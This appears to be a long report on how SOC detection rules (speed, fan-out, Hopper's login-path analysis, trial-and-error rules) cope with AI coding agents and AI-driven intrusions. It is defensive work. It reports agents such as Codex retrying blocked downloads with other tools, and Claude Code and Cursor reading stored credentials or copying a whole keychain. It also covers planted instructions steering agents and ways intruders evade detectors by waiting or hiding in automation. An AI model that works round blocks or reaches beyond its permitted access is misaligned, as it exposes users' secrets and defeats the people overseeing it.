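The figures also measure elapsed time, whereas a rate rule counts actions per minute. An intruder who types three commands a minute can issue 87 in 29 minutes, which is a fast attack for the SOC, without breaking any of the limits discussed here. The eight-minute cloud takeover that Brucato and Clark reported is ambiguous in the same way, because its duration alone isn't enough to work out how many calls the attacker made in any one minute.

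Hutchins's claim that AI-driven attacks are rare has weaker support. He relies on what he has seen as a threat analyst and gives no count, and few defenders look for the kind of evidence that Clark used. GTG-1002, the intrusion at Hugging Face and Sysdig's cases show that agents now carry out real intrusions, and running agents in parallel can make up for a slow model. But Hutchins's objection to using speed as a sign of AI holds even if such attacks become common, because worms and scripts were fast before AI agents existed, and some agents have worked more slowly than an ordinary deployment.

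He proposes instead to act at once on behaviour that legitimate software rarely shows. When endpoint software detects a program copying passwords from a computer's memory, he would have it isolate the machine and lock the account without waiting for an analyst. He accepts that this will sometimes interrupt an employee's work, and for that kind of alert the harm is probably small. The same response to a speed alert would do much more harm, because it could lock the patching tool's account halfway through its 200 servers and leave the rest without security updates.

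## Breadth as a sign of intrusion

A limit on breadth counts the different systems that one account or machine contacts within a set period, known as its fan-out, whereas a speed limit counts an account's actions. For example, 500 logons to one server give a fan-out of one, while a single logon to each of 200 servers gives a fan-out of 200. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms*, part of the non-profit's public catalogue of attack techniques, leaves each defender to set the limit.

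The simplest rule raises an alert when one source reaches more than K systems in a window. Splunk's *Windows Rapid Authentication On Multiple Hosts* sets K at 30 and the window at five minutes. Its query groups successful network logons into five-minute blocks and counts the different target computers separately for each pair of source address and account. An intruder can therefore stay under the threshold by dividing the logons among stolen accounts. Splunk ships the rule disabled and warns that vulnerability scanners and administration tools may trigger it.

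The reasoning behind such rules is older than most of today's automation. MITRE's *User Logged in to Multiple Hosts* (2013) is based on the observation that most people use only one or two machines in a normal working day. MITRE already expected defenders to exempt network administrators.

A second kind of rule raises an alert when a source reaches a system for the first time, regardless of how many systems it reaches. It needs a record of past contacts, often covering about the previous month, but it can catch an intruder who visits only one new system.

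### Why intruders spread, and why automation spreads further

The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely holds what they want, so they map the network by contacting many addresses to see which ones answer. They then use the machine they control to get into others, which is called lateral movement. Mapping produces much more fan-out than lateral movement and is much easier to detect.

Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, re-tested three published detectors on records from a simulated company network. Each score was the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious connection above a random harmless one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 80 and 86 per cent on all malicious connections, including scans, but only between 43 and 53 per cent on lateral movement alone. They may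 therefore find very little when an intruder already has a map of the network or makes one slowly.

Administrative tools have a large fan-out because they are supposed to reach every machine. Ansible, a configuration tool, logs in to each host, copies a small program there, runs it and deletes it. An intruder running commands remotely can leave the same sequence of records. Patching tools also install new software, and backup servers read large amounts of data from each machine. An inventory tool collects details of every machine's hardware and programs. A vulnerability scanner also tries addresses where no machine exists, and it may log in to the machines it finds to check their software versions.

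Some tools work in the opposite direction, with each host contacting a central server for instructions. Each host then has a fan-out of one, and the server receives thousands of connections. This avoids a rule that looks for one source contacting many hosts, but may trigger one that looks for many connections to one destination. Elastic's *Spike in Number of Connections Made to a Destination IP* warns that monitoring tools can cause such spikes when they check whether servers are working. Gateways and proxies can also create fan-out, because many machines' traffic can appear to come from one of their addresses. Elastic's *Suspected Lateral Movement from Compromised Host* lists both among its false positives.

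*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 months of logins at the file-storage company Dropbox. More than 90 per cent of machines logged in to ten or fewer others. The machines that logged in to over 100 belonged to system administrators or ran internal scanning and monitoring. High fan-out at Dropbox was therefore unusual but mostly legitimate.

### A configuration server and an intruder

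Suppose a configuration server logs in to 2,000 hosts every half hour, at a steady pace. It reaches about 333 hosts in each five-minute window and makes 96,000 logins a day. An intruder on an employee's laptop reaches 15 hosts within one window. The company also replaces 20 hosts a day, so the server regularly logs in to hosts it has not contacted before.

| Rule | Configuration server, alerts a day | Intruder on a laptop | Same intruder on the configuration server |
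|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 hosts in five minutes | 288 | None | No additional alert |
| More than 14 hosts in five minutes | 288 | 1 | No additional alert |
| A host never reached before | 20 | Up to 15 | No additional alert |

Any K low enough to catch the intruder also flags the server in every five-minute window of the day. Exempting the server would remove its 288 alerts, and a limit of 14 might then work well on employees' laptops if they behave like most machines at Dropbox. But an intruder who reached one host every 90 minutes would visit all 15 within a day without reaching more than one in any window.

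The rule about new hosts works better for the configuration server, because 1,980 of its 2,000 destinations stay the same from one day to the next. Most of the rule's false alerts come when something changes, and it would raise 2,000 on the server's first day. Elastic's *Lateral Movement Alerts from a Newly Observed User* likewise warns that administrative scripts and automation tools can trigger alerts when a company first introduces them. The rule works less well for pipelines, because they create temporary machines all day and each one may have a new name.

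People also log in to new machines more often than the rule allows for. Ho and colleagues calculated that alerting on every new combination would have produced over 24,000 alerts at Dropbox, or more than 1,600 a month, even after they removed most automated logins. New combinations appeared when employees took turns on call, returned from long holidays or used a service they rarely needed.

### How Hopper follows a login

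Hopper, Ho and colleagues' detector, looks for a change of credentials combined with access to a machine that the original user could not reach. Its designers reasoned that intruders usually move between machines because their first victim's account doesn't give them enough access, so they have to obtain another account along the way.

The data consisted of 784 million successful logins between January 2019 and April 2020, covering 634 accounts and 2,327 machines on Dropbox's corporate network. Ho and colleagues first removed logins that did not give a person or program useful access to another machine, such as print jobs, logins to servers that handle updates or logging, and other by-products of how Windows records authentication. This left about 19.5 million.

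Hopper then filtered out low-risk automation. It marked a combination of source, destination and account as a candidate for removal if the combination occurred at least 24 times a day on average, appeared on at least half of all days and used an account that belonged to no employee. Dropbox's security team reviewed the list. About 30 combinations accounted for more than 16 million logins, mostly from copying files between servers and synchronising code. After the filtering, 3.5 million logins remained.

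The frequency test suits jobs that run at least hourly. A nightly backup or the patching tool that runs every Tuesday would fail it, so their logins would stay in the data. Ho and colleagues describe no separate exception for scanners. Hopper can usually ignore a scanner that starts on its own server and always uses its own account, however many machines it visits, because its credentials don't change.

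To find changes of credentials, Hopper has to work out who was behind each login. Suppose someone logs in from server Y to server Z with Bob's account. The record doesn't show whether Bob did this or someone else on Y had stolen his password. Hopper looks for logins to Y during the previous 24 hours, which was the longest session that Dropbox allowed, and considers three possibilities:

- If only Bob had logged in to Y, Hopper assumes that he continued to Z, and raises no alert.
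- If only Alice had logged in to Y, Hopper infers that she switched to Bob's account. It raises an alert if the path includes a machine that Alice had not used in the previous 30 days.
- If both had logged in, the path is unclear. Hopper scores how rare it is and raises an alert only if it ranks among the most suspicious of the past month.

A laptop gives Hopper better information than a server because it has a known owner. If someone logs in from Alice's laptop with Bob's account, Hopper immediately counts it as a clear switch.

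The score for an unclear path combines three measures of rarity. Two are how often people had previously made the rarest login before the possible switch and the rarest login from the switch onwards. The third is the number of days on which any path had connected the first machine to the last. The SOC chooses how many of these alerts it can handle, and Ho and colleagues set the limit at an average of five a day.

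Some harmless work also involves a change of credentials, so Hopper has further exceptions. It ignores single logins from machines or user accounts less than a week old, recognised set-up work on laptops, approved service accounts and logins through hardened gateways. Service accounts produced about 42,000 paths that would otherwise have looked like clear switches of credentials. Many came from employees whose scripts ran commands on other machines under a shared account.

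### Detection and false alarms at Dropbox

Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement during the period, so the test relied on staged attacks. Dropbox's own professional testers carried out one, and Ho and colleagues simulated another 326 by adding login records to the data. The simulated attackers started on the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some spread as widely as possible, as ransomware does, and others took the shortest route to a valuable server. Some used only connections that employees had used before.

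Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5 per cent, including the one by Dropbox's testers. Nine of the 18 misses came from errors in the records, such as a laptop listed under the wrong owner. In the other nine, the attacker followed routes that employees had used on at least three earlier days.

Hopper also raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about nine a day. If each took ten minutes to investigate, an analyst would spend an hour and a half a day on them. An earlier detector that looked for rare logins raised 27,927 false alarms when catching the same number of attacks.

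Automation still caused many of Hopper's false alarms, even though Hopper doesn't count how many machines a user reaches. Hopper raised 2,216 false alarms over apparently clear switches, and 41.5 per cent of these, or about a quarter of all its false alarms, came from a script that administrators ran to prepare laptops for new owners. The script used an administrator's account on a laptop registered to someone else, which is the pattern that Hopper is designed to detect. There was an exception for this work, but it didn't cover one remote office.

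The detection rate is less certain than the false-alarm count. *LATMA*, a paper on another lateral-movement detector, objects that Ho and colleagues trained and tested Hopper in only one environment and with simulated attacks. The simulation was also built on much the same assumptions as Hopper, since its attackers collected accounts as they moved. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder may not need a second account at a company where many employees have broad access.

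Hopper's results also depend on filtering, which reduced 714 million logins to 2.9 million during the 13 months of testing. Larroche shows how much such choices can inflate a detector's measured performance. When Larroche restored the accounts and login types that earlier tests had left out of data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 702 of 370 million logins were malicious. The best of the three re-tested detectors had an average precision of 0.09 per cent, whereas its developers had reported 32 per cent. Larroche did not re-test Hopper, whose filters rely mainly on facts that a SOC could know before an attack. Even so, Hopper produced nine false alarms a day on a carefully cleaned log, and another company would have to clean its log in the same way to expect a similar rate.

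### Why the path says more than the count

Suppose the configuration server and the intruder each have a fan-out of 15 hosts. The server uses one account throughout. The intruder starts on Alice's laptop, takes an administrator's password from the second machine and uses it to reach the remaining 13. The change of account suggests that whoever was on Alice's laptop has gained access that Alice doesn't have. It would be just as informative if the intruder had stopped after three hosts.

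*CSTS (2026)*, a proposal for a common format for security records, describes lateral movement as the appearance of paths that don't fit the historical role of an account or machine. It is normal for a configuration server to reach 2,000 hosts if its role includes all of them. But a payroll clerk's role might include only four systems, so a route from the clerk's laptop to a password server is suspicious even though it adds only one or two more.

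Hopper can also infer the wrong login path when people and automation share a machine. Suppose Alice logs in to the patching server under her own name to check a setting, and that night the patching tool logs in to 200 hosts with its service account. If nobody had logged in to the server with that account, Hopper's rules would treat Alice as having switched to it. Hopper could then raise an alert for each host that Alice had not used in the past month, unless the company had made an exception.

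### An intruder on the automation server

Ho and colleagues did not test Hopper against an intruder who starts on an automation server, but its rules suggest that it would miss one. For example, an intruder could exploit a software flaw to break into the configuration server without leaving a login record, then use the server's service account to enter 15 of the 2,000 hosts.

The server normally logs in to every host 48 times a day, so each combination easily passes Hopper's frequency test for automation. If the security team had approved these combinations for removal, Hopper would discard the intruder's logins before examining any path. If the team had kept them, Hopper would probably still miss the intruder, because when a path begins on a server, it treats the named account as belonging to whoever made the login. The intruder's logins would therefore look like the service account's usual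 work, with no change of credentials and no new destinations.

Dropbox lost relatively little by filtering out automated logins because they used accounts with few privileges and a restricted set of commands. But a configuration server usually needs administrator rights on every host it manages, so discarding its logins would hide an intruder who was using its account to reach all of those hosts.

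Hopper may still catch the intruder logging in to the configuration server. If they do this from Alice's laptop with an administrator's stolen password, the account doesn't match the laptop's owner, and Hopper would raise an alert if Alice had not used that server in the past month. A SOC that ignores the server's outgoing logins therefore has good reason to keep a strict rule for incoming ones.

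An attacker can also evade Hopper by waiting. Ho and colleagues describe malicious software that stays on a shared server for more than 24 hours, until Hopper no longer connects it to the first stolen account. When another user next logs in to the server, the software uses that user's credentials, and the path appears to be theirs. Hopper's designers assumed a person would carry out the attack by hand and excluded software that spreads by itself. An AI agent's logins would leave the same kinds of records as a person's, but an agent can wait a day without anyone watching it, so the 94.5 per cent figure may not apply to AI-driven intrusions.

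### Parallel workers under one job

A job can use many machines without reaching many of the organisation's existing systems. In a test matrix, a pipeline runs the same tests on different combinations of operating system and software version. Suppose it starts 40 temporary machines that each contact the same three services to fetch code, download components and store results. The job makes 120 connections, but its account reaches only three services. An intruder who enters 15 servers has made fewer connections but gained access to more systems.

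The difference is harder to see if a controller logs in to the 40 machines to start the tests. Its fan-out is 40, and every destination is new. But the machines did not exist before the job, and they hold only what the job puts on them. A rule can take this into account if the pipeline records which machines belong to which job, because the logon records don't include that.

Coding agents can also divide a task among several copies of themselves. If four copies read different parts of a program on one laptop, they produce more activity but no more breadth. If each copy runs on its own cloud machine, the number of sources grows. The parallel instances in the GTG-1002 campaign instead attacked separate organisations, so a large part of the campaign's breadth was invisible to the SOC at any one target.

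### Several sessions on one credential

Parallel work weakens another traditional sign of theft, the use of one account in several places at once. *AWS's Valid Accounts* advises defenders to look for an account logged in to multiple systems simultaneously. MITRE's *Abuse of Domain Accounts* (2025) still lists logons across several hosts and simultaneous sessions from distant locations as signs.

Vendors' settings suggest that breadth often appears without a theft. Netwrix offers a rule for detecting logins with one account from at least X hosts in Y minutes, but recommends monitoring only some accounts or servers to avoid too many events. Palo Alto Networks uses 30 days of training data for its certificate-logon detector, *A user logged on to multiple workstations via Schannel*, and still rates the alerts only "Informational".

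With coding agents, one credential can run many sessions by design. OpenAI's *Access tokens* explains that a token lets automated jobs start Codex under the identity of the person who created it. Anyone who steals the token can do the same. If a developer's jobs run from one to 40 sessions at a time, a thief's single session won't stand out in the count.

Reuse of a refresh token is a related sign. A program exchanges its refresh token for new credentials when the old ones expire, and some systems replace the refresh token at each exchange, so each one works only once. If a thief copies a token, the thief and the owner will eventually both try to use it, and the second attempt shows that two copies exist. But two legitimate jobs that share a saved login can cause the same collision. *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a note on a change to Codex, describes continuing reports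 from users whose refresh token "was already used". Part of the recovery process checks whether another copy of Codex has already updated the saved credentials.

OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* tells users not to share one saved login across simultaneous jobs or multiple machines, partly because one job may replace the token before another can use it. The advice is meant to keep jobs running, but following it also makes theft easier to detect. If a company gives each machine its own login and runs that machine's jobs one after another, a second simultaneous session on a login means someone has either copied the credential or broken the rule. If 40 workers share a token, the SOC would need to know which machines they run on to judge whether a forty-first session is suspicious.

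## Trial and error as a sign of intrusion: the evidence from coding agents

When a download is blocked, a conventional script repeats the command or stops, whereas a person at the keyboard can try another tool. Defenders have therefore treated a change of method after a failure as evidence of a live adversary reacting to the results. Sophos' *Attackers Don’t Break In. They Log In* similarly describes "active adversaries" as skilled criminals who adapt their techniques to get round security controls.

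Ballmer applies the same idea to AI and recommends flagging several failed attempts followed by a successful switch at machine speed. He describes the profiles that defenders will find in their telemetry for human, scripted and AI attackers, but a coding agent doing its job would also match the AI profile.

Detecting trial and error takes more information than counting logons or API calls. A rule has to establish that the first attempt failed, that the second came from the same source, and that both had the same purpose. A record of a program starting doesn't show whether the program succeeded, although endpoint software does record the actions it blocks. The purpose is harder to establish. Two commands that fetch the same web address clearly have the same purpose, but if an agent fails to read one password file and then opens another, the log may contain nothing that connects the two attempts.

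### How bots and people behaved on decoy machines

Some evidence that scripts behave differently from people comes from honeypots, decoy machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Towards Identifying Human Actions, Intent, and Severity of APT Attacks* (Chacon, McKeown and Macfarlane, 2020) describes an earlier study by Kemppainen and Kovanen, who recognised bots partly by the regular gap between their commands, almost always four seconds. The bots also continued to the next command even after an error. Kemppainen and Kovanen attributed only 37 interactions, or 2.3 per cent, to people. *Picky Attackers* (Barron and Nikiforakis, 2017) similarly reports that bots did the same things on any machine, whereas people ran more commands on honeypots with realistic files.

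People did not always adapt, however. *Lessons learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (Alata, Nicomette and colleagues, 2007) examined 38 intrusions into a decoy Linux machine. In 26 of them, the intruder corrected typing mistakes with the backspace key, so was very probably a person. A firewall blocked web downloads, so the intruders' usual download command, wget, failed. They could have used sftp over their existing connection, but only 30 per cent did. Others left, came back hours or days later and tried wget again, in some cases several times.

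A rule that required a change of method would have missed most of these intruders. They were mostly unskilled, and a few dozen break-ins from two decades ago can't establish the rule's recall against today's criminals. Still, the result suggests that whether attackers change method depends on their skill as well as on whether they are human.

Language models have since given software some of that skill. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, puts autonomous agents in a tier between scripted bots and skilled people because the agents can change strategy during an attack. Coding agents, which companies install on purpose, have much the same ability.

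### Codex and the Python installer

In one example from Sophos's analysis of endpoint data, OpenAI's Codex tried to download and run a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site. It first tried certutil, a Windows tool for managing security certificates that can also download files. Attackers often use certutil for downloads because a Microsoft tool already on the machine attracts less suspicion than one they bring themselves.

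| Time | What Codex tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | certutil, to fetch the installer from python.org | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | certutil, same address, different place to save the file | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with certutil | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | bitsadmin, same address | Blocked by a different rule |

Bitsadmin manages background file transfers in Windows, and attackers use it for the same purpose as certutil. Sophos says this kind of switch "is exactly what separates an active adversary from a dumb script", and that harmless agents now make it routinely. The case shows that a harmless agent can do this, but it is harder to assess whether they do it routinely, because Sophos prints only one such timeline and doesn't count the others.

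Codex also made at least four attempts with certutil before it changed tools. Sophos doesn't explain the ten-minute gap between the second and third rows. The switch then took three seconds. A rule that flagged two download tools fetching the same address within a minute would have caught the switch and produced a benign positive.

Blocking added to the number of alerts because Codex responded to each block with another attempt. One harmless download produced at least five blocked commands under two rules. Uetz and colleagues assumed that an attack is more likely than ordinary activity to trigger different rules close together, and here Codex triggered both rules within three seconds.

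Tests suggest that coding agents both adapt and repeat themselves. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through typed commands, found that 92 per cent of successful runs, but only 37 per cent of failed runs, responded to at least one sign of an error while recovery was still possible. An agent can respond to an error without changing tools, so these figures don't measure how often agents switch tools.

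*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents whose tools were unreliable. In 48.6 per cent of failed runs, the agent kept calling tools intensively without recovering, and in another 26.7 per cent it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. To a defender, these runs could look like a script that repeats a step or stops. An intruder's agent can presumably fail in the same ways, so a SOC can't rule out an AI-driven intrusion just because the activity is repetitive.

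### What coding agents do to a rule about switching

Suppose the earlier organisation, with ten hostile sessions among 1,000,000 a day, uses a rule that raises an alert whenever a session changes method after a block. Half the hostile sessions do this. Before the organisation adopts coding agents, one harmless session in 10,000 also does, so the rule raises about 100 false alerts and five true ones a day, a precision of 4.8 per cent.

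Coding agents then start running 50,000 of the harmless sessions, and one in five of these sessions changes method after a block. False alerts rise to about 10,100 a day, and only one alert in about 2,000 is real. Recall is still 50 per cent because the intruders behave as before.

The one-in-five rate is a guess. If only one agent session in 100 changed method, the rule would raise about 600 false alerts a day and have a precision of 0.8 per cent. Even then, a small group of developers would cause most of the false alerts.

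The SOC could apply the rule only to machines where nobody runs coding agents, such as payroll computers or a database server. False alerts would fall back to about 95 a day, but the rule would no longer cover developers' machines, which often hold the passwords and cloud keys that an intruder wants. The SOC would also need an accurate list of the machines where agents run, but employees can install many agents without asking the IT department.

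### Agents that read stored passwords

The Codex case comes from a wider set of Sophos data on AI agents, covering seven days in June 2026. Sophos looked at Windows machines on which an agent, or a program started by one, had matched a detection rule. It counted machines rather than events, so an agent that retried a download 50 times would add no more to the total than one that tried once.

Among the rules that block activity, 56.2 per cent of these matches concerned credential access (attempts to reach passwords and similar secrets) and 28.8 per cent concerned execution (running code in ways that attackers favour). Among the silent rules, which only record activity, 38.5 per cent of matches concerned evasion of defences and 34.0 per cent concerned command and control, the communication between an intruder and the machines they have taken over. Sophos explains that agents make network calls,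 start other programs and write commands in ways that overlap with attackers' methods.

The most common credential rule detects programs that decrypt the passwords and other sensitive data saved in a browser. In one case, Claude Code triggered the rule while using GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. To operate a web browser with one of these skills, it started a chain of programs that ended with PowerShell, a Windows command tool, decrypting saved browser data. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless but still thought it should be blocked, because password-stealing software performs the same decryption.

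Another case was harder to judge. Claude Code closed the running browser, then ran a Python script that opened the browser's credential stores. It also ran a command to list the logins saved in Windows. The agent was in a mode that lets it act without asking the user for permission, which Anthropic's documentation warns is risky. Sophos wrote that the list command alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call, but did not say what the developer was trying to do.

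Sophos concluded that some rules need adjustment to recognise known agents, while others should keep firing because the activity is risky whoever starts it. It had already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that detected unusual formatting attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands, because agents had begun to write commands in a similar style.

The second kind includes reading stored passwords and writing to the Windows startup folder, which makes a program run each time the user logs in. Sophos blocked Cursor from putting a script there but couldn't confirm what the script was for. Sophos also includes trying one download tool after another in this group, so it would keep blocking what Codex did even though the installer was genuine.

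The Hacker News (2026) gives a further reason to keep such rules. Researchers have tricked a coding agent into running an attacker's code by planting instructions in material it read. A SOC that trusts everything a known agent does would also trust that code. The article suggests exceptions for an agent's ordinary downloads and oddly formatted commands, but none for access to stored credentials.

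False positives can also make endpoint software stricter. A feature called Adaptive Attack Protection accounted for 4.1 per cent of the blocking total. Walsh, in *Context-sensitive defenses in Sophos Endpoint*, explains that it switches on when Sophos detects a "hands-on-keyboard" attack, which a person appears to be carrying out live. It then blocks actions that are usually harmless but that attackers often abuse. In every case Sophos examined, the feature had stopped an agent from running a program that few other customers used, and none of the programs appeared malicious. Sophos doesn't say what had switched the feature on, but if an agent's own trial and error did, one false positive would have caused others.

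Sophos gives only percentages, and the underlying counts may be small. The four credential rules account for 42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 per cent of the credential matches, which fits counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. The three published shares of the blocking total likewise fit 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger totals would also fit, but a few dozen machines could have produced these charts.

Sophos also doesn't report how many machines ran agents without matching a rule, so a reader can't tell whether agents match a rule on one machine in five or one in 5,000. Sophos describes the shift as not yet large and the data as a first pass.

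### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that roughly 73,000 of about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer customers' SOCs, or 0.43 per cent, were related to AI. Intezer, where Fishbein works, sells software that sorts security alerts automatically. Coding agents caused most of the AI-related alerts. Others came from employees giving AI services access to their work accounts and from phishing e-mails that used AI companies' names.

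Intezer sorted the alerts according to what had actually happened. The numbers in the last column follow from the published shares.

| Category | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that matched a detection rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | No break-in, but a genuine exposure | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

One false positive came from a rule for detecting reverse shells, which are connections that let an intruder send commands to a machine. The rule reported a possible reverse shell when Codex used PowerShell to look for a free port on the same computer, launch a Python script from the developer's project and save the script's output to a file. These commands only set up a local program.

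In one example from the risk category, an agent needed a single token from the macOS keychain, where the system stores passwords and keys. It copied the whole keychain to a temporary file, briefly exposing every secret in it without any attacker being involved. The developer had presumably permitted the task, but a SOC would still want to know how the agent carried it out.

The real attacks were not AI-driven intrusions. Fishbein found that none of them came from a company's own agents, and the ones described are phishing e-mails with subjects such as a supposed payment to Anthropic or an invitation to an OpenAI event. A phishing e-mail is a compromise only if someone falls for it, so some of the 15 may not meet Intezer's own definition.

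Fishbein's discussion of real attacks also includes a case in which Cursor copied the memory of a running program, a known way to steal passwords. The agent was probably trying to fix a software problem. Hutchins would isolate the machine at once and accept the interruption this causes, but coding agents could make such interruptions more common.

A few detection rules produced many of the false positives. One rule at one customer produced 55 per cent of all the alerts that Intezer's system had judged critical, because a coding agent was using a Windows file-unpacking tool to set up its working environment. For the AI-related rules that raised the most alerts, 77 to 99 per cent of alerts were harmless.

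A rule for ClickFix was an exception, with only 37 per cent of its alerts benign. ClickFix is a trick in which a criminal persuades someone to paste a malicious command into their own computer. Fishbein explains that the rule often matched agents running without permission checks, so many of the alerts that were not benign indicated unsafe settings rather than a ClickFix attack.

AI-related alerts grew by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times their earlier level. Fishbein uses this figure in one place for their share of all alerts and in another for their number. Both can be true only if the total number of alerts stayed about the same. The article also mentions 18-fold growth in six months without explaining the difference. Intezer added customers during the study, which could account for part of the increase in the number of alerts.

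The sorting is also uncertain. Fishbein doesn't explain how Intezer checked so many alerts or how often its classifications were wrong. Intezer's automatic system judged 79.8 per cent of the alerts benign, but Intezer later classed 94.1 per cent as noise, so at least 14 per cent were noise that the system had not recognised as benign. Intezer also has a commercial interest in finding that most alerts don't need a human analyst, although Fishbein's first recommendation is to adjust old rules, which a SOC can do without buying anything.

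The 94.1 per cent figure is the share of AI-related alerts that were harmless, not a false-positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of harmless agent sessions that raised no alert, which neither Intezer nor Sophos gives. The rules in their data were also mostly written to detect ordinary attack techniques such as password theft, so the results don't measure the error rate of a detector designed for AI-driven intrusions.

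### A case that Elastic left open

Some alerts about coding agents remain ambiguous after investigation. Elastic examined a developer's Mac that had raised alerts from 20 to 23 July 2026. The first alert was about software for private network connections, which companies use legitimately but malware scanners sometimes flag. On 22 July, the number of programs started by AI tools rose sharply.

The most serious activity came the next day, when commands running under Claude Code did the following:

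- They sent a username and password to a temporary web address and retrieved figures on spending from the application there.
- They opened a tunnel through Cloudflare, an internet services company, that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet.
- They installed LaunchAgents, settings that make macOS start programs automatically, to keep the tunnel running after a restart.

Before the login, one command checked the login page repeatedly until it responded. Malware can behave similarly while waiting for instructions from its operator, but a developer's script may also do this while waiting for a program to start. The session also involved three tunnel services, but Elastic doesn't report that any of them failed, so the use of all three isn't evidence of switching from one to another until one worked.

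Elastic thought the developer might have been using the agent to manage a private dashboard remotely, or that the activity might have been something more serious. The tunnel services and commands fitted the first explanation, but an intruder could have used them too. Elastic did not choose between the two. It advised analysts to record both explanations where the evidence supports both, and not to automatically close alerts about passwords, tunnels or LaunchAgents just because Claude or Cursor had started the programs.

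Following that advice can produce false positives, because harmless agents often do some of these things. One command in the data read Claude Code's own login token from the keychain and displayed it. According to Elastic, this is documented behaviour of the product, though it looks like credential theft. The rule that recorded it also records routine commands, such as checking which files have changed in a project. Elastic treats the rule's matches as background information until other evidence appears.

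Another rule from Elastic (2026) is much stricter. If Elastic's endpoint software raises an alert about a program that an AI tool started, directly or through other programs, the rule creates a second alert with critical severity and a risk score of 99. Elastic reasons that the activity could come from hidden instructions in something the agent read or from a malicious add-on. The rule ignores alerts from four existing rules, most of which already deal specifically with AI tools.

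If Elastic's software had raised an alert about Codex's blocked downloads, this rule would have made it critical. Intezer found no compromise by a company's own agent among its 73,000 alerts. At companies like Intezer's customers, then, nearly all of these critical alerts would probably be false positives for a team looking for intruders. The rule makes more sense where few people use agents, or where the SOC also wants to find agents that behave unsafely.

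Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* rule detects agents that start with their permission checks switched off. It has medium severity and a risk score of 47. Elastic expects false positives from isolated test machines and internal scripts, and notes that each start produces one alert. A team that starts 200 agents a day this way would receive 200 alerts a day, each before the agent had tried anything, unless it made an exception for those machines or users.

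## Why behaviour alone cannot separate some automation from an intruder

Elastic left the developer's Mac case open because the same commands fitted both a private dashboard and something more serious. A better rule or another log would sometimes settle such a case. But if two programs leave identical records, no rule based only on those records can tell them apart. Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis make this argument in *Detecting Shadow AI* and call such pairs behavioural twins.

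### The argument step by step

Canale and Soulis divide the footprint of a running program p, meaning everything a defender can observe about it, into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The second part, ι, is identity, meaning text that names a particular product or service, such as the folder a product installs into, the publisher that signed it or the internet name of the server it contacts. The first part, β, is behaviour, which covers every other observable, including the programs started, the files changed, and the number, timing and duration of connections. The names of general-purpose programs such as python.exe count as behaviour because they indicate the kind of work being done, not the product doing it.

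The argument then runs as follows:

1. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).
2. A behavioural detector f computes its verdict from β alone.
3. The same input produces the same verdict, so f(a) = f(b).
4. If a is an AI agent and b is not, f either misses a or wrongly flags b.

If an intruder and a legitimate program behave identically, behaviour alone cannot separate them. Canale and Soulis rightly call this trivial, so only the existence of such twins needs evidence. They show how to make one from an agent that contacts a language model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. Replacing the model's address with that of a package index, a public list of software components, turns the agent into an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour.

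A detector that produces a score can't separate twins either, because it gives them the same score. Suppose 10,000 sessions a day share one footprint and one of them is hostile. If the SOC flags them all, it catches the hostile session, but its precision is only 0.01 per cent. If it flags a random tenth, it receives 1,000 alerts a day and catches the hostile session one day in ten on average, so precision is still 0.01 per cent. No threshold can raise that precision without information from outside β.

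### The test on one workstation

To test detectors on twins, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents and ran them on a Windows laptop. No language model was involved. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real model service, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. The researchers also ran three AI components that were not agents, such as a script that called a model but had no tools, and nine benign workloads. Of the nine, three were twins of the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks, such as downloading and building software, and one was a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools.

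Each program ran for about half a minute, and the researchers repeated the series five times as an ordinary user. They compared two behavioural rules with Agent Detector, their own open-source tool. The narrower rule flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) that had an encrypted web connection open and had started a shell. The broader rule applied the same test to any program. Agent Detector looked for similar behaviour, but also checked whether the remote service was on its list of AI services and considered other evidence, such as settings and installed software.

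| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other benign workloads flagged (of 6) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 3 | 1 | 69% | 75% |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 3 | 1 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

These figures count a program as flagged if the detector caught it in most of the five runs. Both behavioural rules flagged every twin, as expected from the argument. They also flagged npm install, which developers routinely use to add components to a project. Outside the prepared tests, the broader rule flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop program on the same laptop.

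The precision figures depend on how many twins the researchers chose to include. Without the three twins, nine of the narrower rule's ten alerts would have been correct, a precision of 90 per cent. The figures are also very uncertain because the test had only 12 agents and nine benign workloads. With the twins included, the 95 per cent confidence interval for precision is 39 to 91 per cent for the narrower rule and 74 to 100 per cent for Agent Detector.

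Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance for other reasons too. Canale and Soulis corrected two faults in the tool after seeing earlier results, so five of the 21 agents and benign workloads were no longer fair tests. Two agents counted as found although the tool caught them in only three of five runs. When the researchers repeated the series with administrator rights, the tool found 11 of the 12 agents.

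### Identity evidence that expires

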